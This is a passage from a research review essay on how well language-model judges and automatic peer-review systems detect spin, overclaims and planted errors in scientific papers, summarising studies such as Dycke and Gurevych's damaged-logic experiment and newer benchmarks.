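Stronger quantifiers are much less open to dispute. The annotators confirmed 31 of the 32 cases and agreed with one another 96% of the time, but the language model judges kept the same verdict more than half the time.

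Disagreement among the annotators also does not explain the difference between scope and strength. They agreed about equally often on both (90% for scope and 89% for strength), and the difference was 0.125 on the 217 edits where all three gave the same answer.

### Noticing an overreach and using it

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models can recognise an overreach without allowing for it in their ratings. The researchers tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts containing spin, meaning language that overstates the benefit of a treatment. None of the trials had a statistically significant main result. For an earlier experiment with human experts, medical researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract that was nearly the same length.

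When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were correct 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct 97% of the time. Yet spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.71 points for the experts. Even the models that were good at detecting spin were influenced by it more than the experts were.

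Asking each model to look for spin before rating the benefit reduced the effect of spin to 1.14 points, compared with 1.94 when the model was told whether the abstract contained spin. Asking models to look for spin first helped less on a larger set of abstracts, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

Some neutral versions differ from the originals in more than tone because they include results the originals omitted, so part of the 3.38 points may be a reasonable response to missing information. The models are also old. Still, the improvement from asking first is hard to explain if the models couldn't detect the spin at all.

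Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for a similar gap in 22 models. He trained a simple classifier to predict the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim from a model's internal activity. The median score was 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When asked to grade the evidence themselves, the models did no better than chance.

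This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it sounds, because the classifier relied largely on the wording of the claims, and what it learned did not carry over to new medical topics. The models also saw only a short claim, without the studies behind it, so they had little basis for grading it.

A bias toward confident language could also explain why removing a hedge changed the fewest verdicts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. The share of GPT-4's correct answers that a small Llama 3 judge accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For a larger Llama 3 judge, the share fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. People judged the same answers on correctness, regardless of how certain they sounded.

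If the newer judges have a milder form of this bias, a claim with "may" removed would lose marks for overreaching but gain some for sounding sure, so its grade might hardly change. Chen and colleagues could check this by counting how many of their existing grades rose and how many fell after each kind of edit.

A judge that overlooks hedges may still be good at detecting other faults. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid causal claims from ones that rest only on a correlation. GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid claims and rejected all the invalid ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones, which means that much of its apparent skill came from rejecting most claims.

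## Automatic peer reviewers given papers with faulty logic

An automatic peer reviewer has a harder job than the judges in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which graded one sentence at a time. It has to read a whole research paper, find any overreach itself and decide whether to mention it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt damaged the logic of published AI papers and compared 12 systems' reviews of the original and damaged versions. The damage had no statistically significant effect on any system's reviews. In tests from 2026, the best systems caught more than 70% of planted errors, but many of those errors were of other kinds.

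### A paper as a chain of support

Dycke and Gurevych describe the logic of an empirical paper as a graph with four levels. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are what the paper claims to contribute. The argument about school start times would look like this:

- Method: compare 12 schools that moved their start time with 12 similar schools that did not.
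- Result: attendance rose by three points in the first group and did not change in the second.
- Conclusion: attendance improved more at the schools that started later.
- Finding: later start times probably raise attendance.

A finding is sound only if the conclusions it rests on are all sound and together support it. The same rule applies to conclusions and the results they rest on. A result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly have produced that result.

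Judging a method takes outside knowledge, such as what counts as a fair comparison in the field. Dycke and Gurevych put faults in the links higher up in the paper's argument because those can mostly be checked from the paper alone. If a reviewer misses these faults, a lack of outside knowledge can't explain why.

They had GPT-4o-mini extract the graph from each paper, rank the findings by importance and plan the damage on the graph before rewriting the text. People who checked 139 of the extracted items judged 77% of them factually accurate.

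### Three damaging edits and four controls

| Level | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | A speech model that beat some earlier systems now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Adds an invented result that the experiments don't contain | A 5% gain in accuracy on a mathematics test is joined by "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
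| Result | Negates or weakens a result but leaves the conclusion in place | ChatGPT's consistency score in a table falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

Some of the examples are more damaging than others. Nothing in the paper supports the invented 7%, but a consistency score of 0.807 might still support a claim that ChatGPT is fairly consistent.

The four control edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched spelling between American and British, added small language errors, or changed the layout by adding spaces and moving tables and captions to the end.

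The 133 original papers were accepted at four leading AI and language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. They yielded 391 damaged versions and 540 controls. Damaged versions differed from their originals by an average of 579 characters and controls by 771, so the damaged versions did not stand out by the amount of changed text.

The earlier success rates (90.2% of the edits harmed soundness and 79.4% were minimal) come from three researchers with postgraduate training, who checked 92 of the damaged items. Their agreement on whether an edit harmed soundness was weak, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they answered yes or no, two of them agreed only about 60% of the time. A single person judged 67 of the 92 items, so the 90.2% figure is less certain than it looks.

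### Average treatment effects

A review is several paragraphs of free text, so there is no single verdict to compare. Dycke and Gurevych used three measures:

- the number of topics related to soundness that the review discusses, which should rise when the logic is damaged;
- the share of its statements about the paper that are positive, which should fall;
- the overall score, which should also fall.

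They then borrowed an idea from medical trials. The edit is the treatment, and its effect is the change in the review:

> effect of an edit = measure for the edited version − measure for the original

The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all the papers. An average suits peer review because a reviewer may have good reason not to mention a flaw in one paper, for instance when another problem matters more. Over hundreds of papers, however, damaged logic should make reviews more critical.

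The effect of the damage itself is the difference between the average effects for the damaged versions and the controls. For the overall score, this difference is the corrected score gap with its sign reversed.

Testing that difference takes some care, because all the edited versions of a paper share one original review. If that review happened to be unusually harsh, every edited version would seem to have improved. Dycke and Gurevych therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model. In simplified form, it looks like this:

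> change in review = a + b × damaged + paper effect + random error

Here "damaged" is 1 for a damaged version and 0 for a control. The paper effect captures anything that shifts all versions of one paper together, and b is the further change caused by damage. The researchers tested whether b could be zero and corrected for multiple comparisons because they tested many systems.

To rank the systems, they divided the difference by the ordinary variation in a system's reviews:

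> z = |average effect of damage − average effect of controls| / standard deviation of the control effects

Suppose harmless edits change a reviewer's scores by −0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and damaging edits change them by −0.3 on average. Then z is |−0.3 − (−0.1)| / 1, or 0.2. If the standard deviation were 0.1, z would be 2. A system's final z is the average over the three measures.

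### Twelve systems and a simulated reviewer

Nine of the 12 systems were general language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to write a review. Some also received the conference's reviewing guidelines. The other three were specialised systems. TreeReviewer splits reviewing among several agents, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer were trained on real peer reviews.

None of the reviewers responded significantly more to damaged logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. Before the correction, two of the 36 tests had p-values below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance (36 × 0.05 = 1.8).

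Reviewer2 had the highest z, at 0.126. Its underlying model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was one of the weakest in the experiment. The other systems ranged from 0.018 to 0.078.

These values are even less impressive than they look, because z ignores the direction of the difference and so averages above zero even when the damage has no effect on scores. With 391 damaged versions and 540 controls, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/391 + 1/540), or 0.066 standard deviations, if the versions are independent and equally variable. Chance alone would then give an average z of about 0.05, close to the 12 systems' average of 0.057.

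Dycke and Gurevych also built a simulated reviewer to check that their test could detect a reaction to flaws. It started from GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. For a control version of the paper, it only paraphrased that review. For a damaged version, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. Its z was 1.702, and the effect was significant on all three measures.

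This shows that the measures respond when a review mentions the flaw and marks the paper down, so the null result can't be explained by measures that never change. But the simulated reviewer was much more consistent than a real one. The points in its reviews of original and control papers overlapped by 0.96, where 1 means identical points, compared with 0.27 to 0.57 for the real systems whose overlap was measured.

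That steadiness inflates its z. A real reviewer might deduct a full point whenever it detects the flaw, but its scores might also vary after harmless edits with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it detected every flaw, its z for the score would be 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If it detected one in five, the average drop would be 0.2 points and z would be 0.13, about the same as the best real system's.

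### What the null result rules out

With a standard error of about 0.066, the test would detect a true effect of 0.13 standard deviations only about half the time, even before the correction, so the experiment can't show that any particular system missed every flaw. But if all 12 systems had been like the reviewer that notices one flaw in five, about six should have shown a significant drop in score before the correction, and none did. Either most of them noticed fewer flaws than that, or the flaws they noticed hardly affected their scores.

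Some edits may have been hard to catch for reasons other than poor reasoning. The systems had to find two or three changed passages in a long paper. Dycke and Gurevych also removed the appendices and truncated papers that were too long for a model, so some systems may never have seen the damaged passage. A charitable reviewer could have assumed that an invented result, such as the 7% improvement, was in the missing appendix. However, the edits targeted the finding that the extraction model had ranked most important, which a reviewer should read with some care.

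The noise in the reviews is itself a weakness in the systems, because an author who changes "colour" to "color" should not receive a substantially different list of criticisms. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the differences to sensitivity to surface features. But they don't report running a system twice on the same unedited paper, so some of the variation may be random, particularly in Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which ran with settings that make their output vary.

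Human reviewers did not assess the damaged papers for comparison, and they might have missed many of the flaws too. *FLAWS* (2025), a later collection of papers with planted errors, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and still recommended acceptance.

The models were also fairly weak. Dycke and Gurevych published the experiment in a journal in 2026, but they ran the reviewers in mid-2025 and relied heavily on small models such as GPT-4o-mini.

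### Counting mentions in the same papers

Gurevych's group later reused the damaged papers to test other systems. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) had seven systems review 115 of the papers in each of their three damaged versions. They counted how often a review listed the planted flaw among the paper's weaknesses, rather than comparing reviews from before and after the damage.

| System | Finding | Conclusion | Result | All |
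|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 26% | 20% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 12% | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

These figures are compatible with the null result. A reviewer that mentions 2% to 27% of the flaws is close to the range where the average effect would often be too small to detect.

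The true rates may be slightly lower, because GPT-5.4 nano decided whether each review had mentioned the flaw, and in a check of 50 of its decisions, 88% of the detections it counted were real. The others were often general remarks on a related subject, such as a request to discuss how widely the results apply.

ProReviewer, Fang and colleagues' own system, keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads, then writes its review from the log. Readers can therefore check whether the log recorded a flaw that the review missed. The group examined 50 missed flaws at each level. For 44% of the missed conclusion flaws, the log recorded the inconsistency, but the review left it out in favour of other criticisms, such as missing comparisons with other methods.

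ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the conclusion flaws. If the sample is typical, the system detected another 32% (44% of the remaining 73%) without reporting them, for a total of about 59%. Judging a system only by its finished reviews can therefore badly underestimate how many flaws it detects, although detecting a flaw doesn't help an author who receives only a review that omits it.

For about half of the result flaws it missed, the system had not compared an altered number with the relevant table or figure. The hardest finding flaws reversed cause and effect. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed finding flaws, of which 12 were of this kind, and the system had mentioned only three of those 12, vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so the reviewer has to work out which one the experiment could have shown.

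### Newer models and other planted errors

Dycke and Gurevych discuss earlier work by Zhang and Abernethy that reported a higher detection rate, with GPT-4o-mini finding about 40% of the errors in a set of research papers. They argue that many such errors test memory more than reasoning, since a model can, for instance, spot a mistake in a well-known formula by remembering the correct one.

The instructions given to the reviewer probably matter too. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, point out that the earlier work used prompts written to extract errors. When they gave Zhang and Abernethy's collection of withdrawn papers to four systems that write ordinary reviews, the reviews matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal only 2% to 16% of the time. The models and scoring differed from those in the earlier work, so the comparison is loose.

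The clearest evidence about newer models comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were wrong mathematics, inconsistent numbers, misrepresented citations, and general problems such as a typo, a mismatch between methods and results, or an abstract that contradicts the paper. Three models reviewed every paper under two prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions.

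| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The papers and errors were the same for every model, so the differences come from the model and the prompt. With the short prompt, the detection rate varied by about 50 percentage points across models. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. Two small models trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

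The general problems include the errors most similar to Dycke and Gurevych's, such as references to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 found about two thirds of the general problems even with the short prompt, which suggests real progress. But the category also includes typos, and nobody has reported how GPT-5.5 does on the papers that Dycke and Gurevych damaged.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests automatic reviewers on papers with planted errors, with a separate category for faulty reasoning, such as circular arguments and missing cases in a proof. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary. It found 71.6% of all the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. For reasoning errors, the rates were 70% and 60%.

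The reasoning results are much less certain than the totals. Every system's score in that category is a multiple of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten such errors, so the difference between 70% and 60% could be a single error. Other categories also tested logic. The single prompt caught 67% of the errors in experimental design and interpretation, which included reversed causes, and OpenAIReview caught 85%.

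Teo and colleagues, mostly at Sakana AI, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Like Dycke and Gurevych, they first had a model map each paper's claims and evidence, but they used the map to grade how serious each contradiction was. Contradicting a main claim counted as distance 0, contradicting a point directly linked to a main claim counted as distance 1, and so on. Their system, which reads the paper three times before writing a review, found more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, and detection generally fell as the distance grew.

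Their system ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and reviewed each paper four times, and a contradiction counted as detected if any of the four reviews mentioned it. The older systems they compared it with ran on GPT models, and the best of them found about a quarter as many of the contradictions at distance 0. When they switched one of these older systems to Claude, its detection rate rose considerably but stayed well below their own system's, so both the model and the reading procedure seem to matter.

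### More comments and more detections

A reviewer can also find more planted errors by making more comments. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 with high reasoning effort and 66 without. Without high reasoning effort, it made 704 comments, about 70 per paper, so fewer than one in ten could have been about a planted error. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, made 125 comments and caught 30 errors. The remaining comments may describe genuine problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them.

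Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Reviewer3 caught 26.5% of the errors they tested. They suggest that it does poorly partly because it reports only a handful of high-priority problems, though a busy author might prefer a short list to 70 comments.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the systems review clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they raised were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often: among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

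Even a low rate of false complaints doesn't fully replace the comparison that Dycke and Gurevych made. Suppose a reviewer criticizes the causal claims as too strong in 27% of the papers with an inflated causal claim, but also in 20% of the originals. Its detection rate would be 27%, but inflating the claims would have added only seven percentage points. Checking reviews of the original papers for the same criticism would reveal this. Teo and colleagues came close to this check when they tested their scoring model on unmodified papers. It correctly found no planted contradiction 99.9% of the time, so general complaints probably did little to raise their detection rates.

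### Omissions and real mistakes

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported the ones that worked.

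The systems never saw the complete version for comparison, as with the medical notes that Fox and colleagues used. Dycke and Gurevych's edits mostly don't test omissions, because they change or add claims rather than remove evidence.

As in the tests by Li and colleagues, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues did not flow properly from the surrounding sentences, which could have made them easier to detect. Teo and colleagues' system found more than 70% of the most serious planted contradictions, but its reviews of the withdrawn papers matched the real error only 16% of the time, or 26% with more lenient scoring. The subject may account for part of the drop, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems had been designed for machine learning papers.
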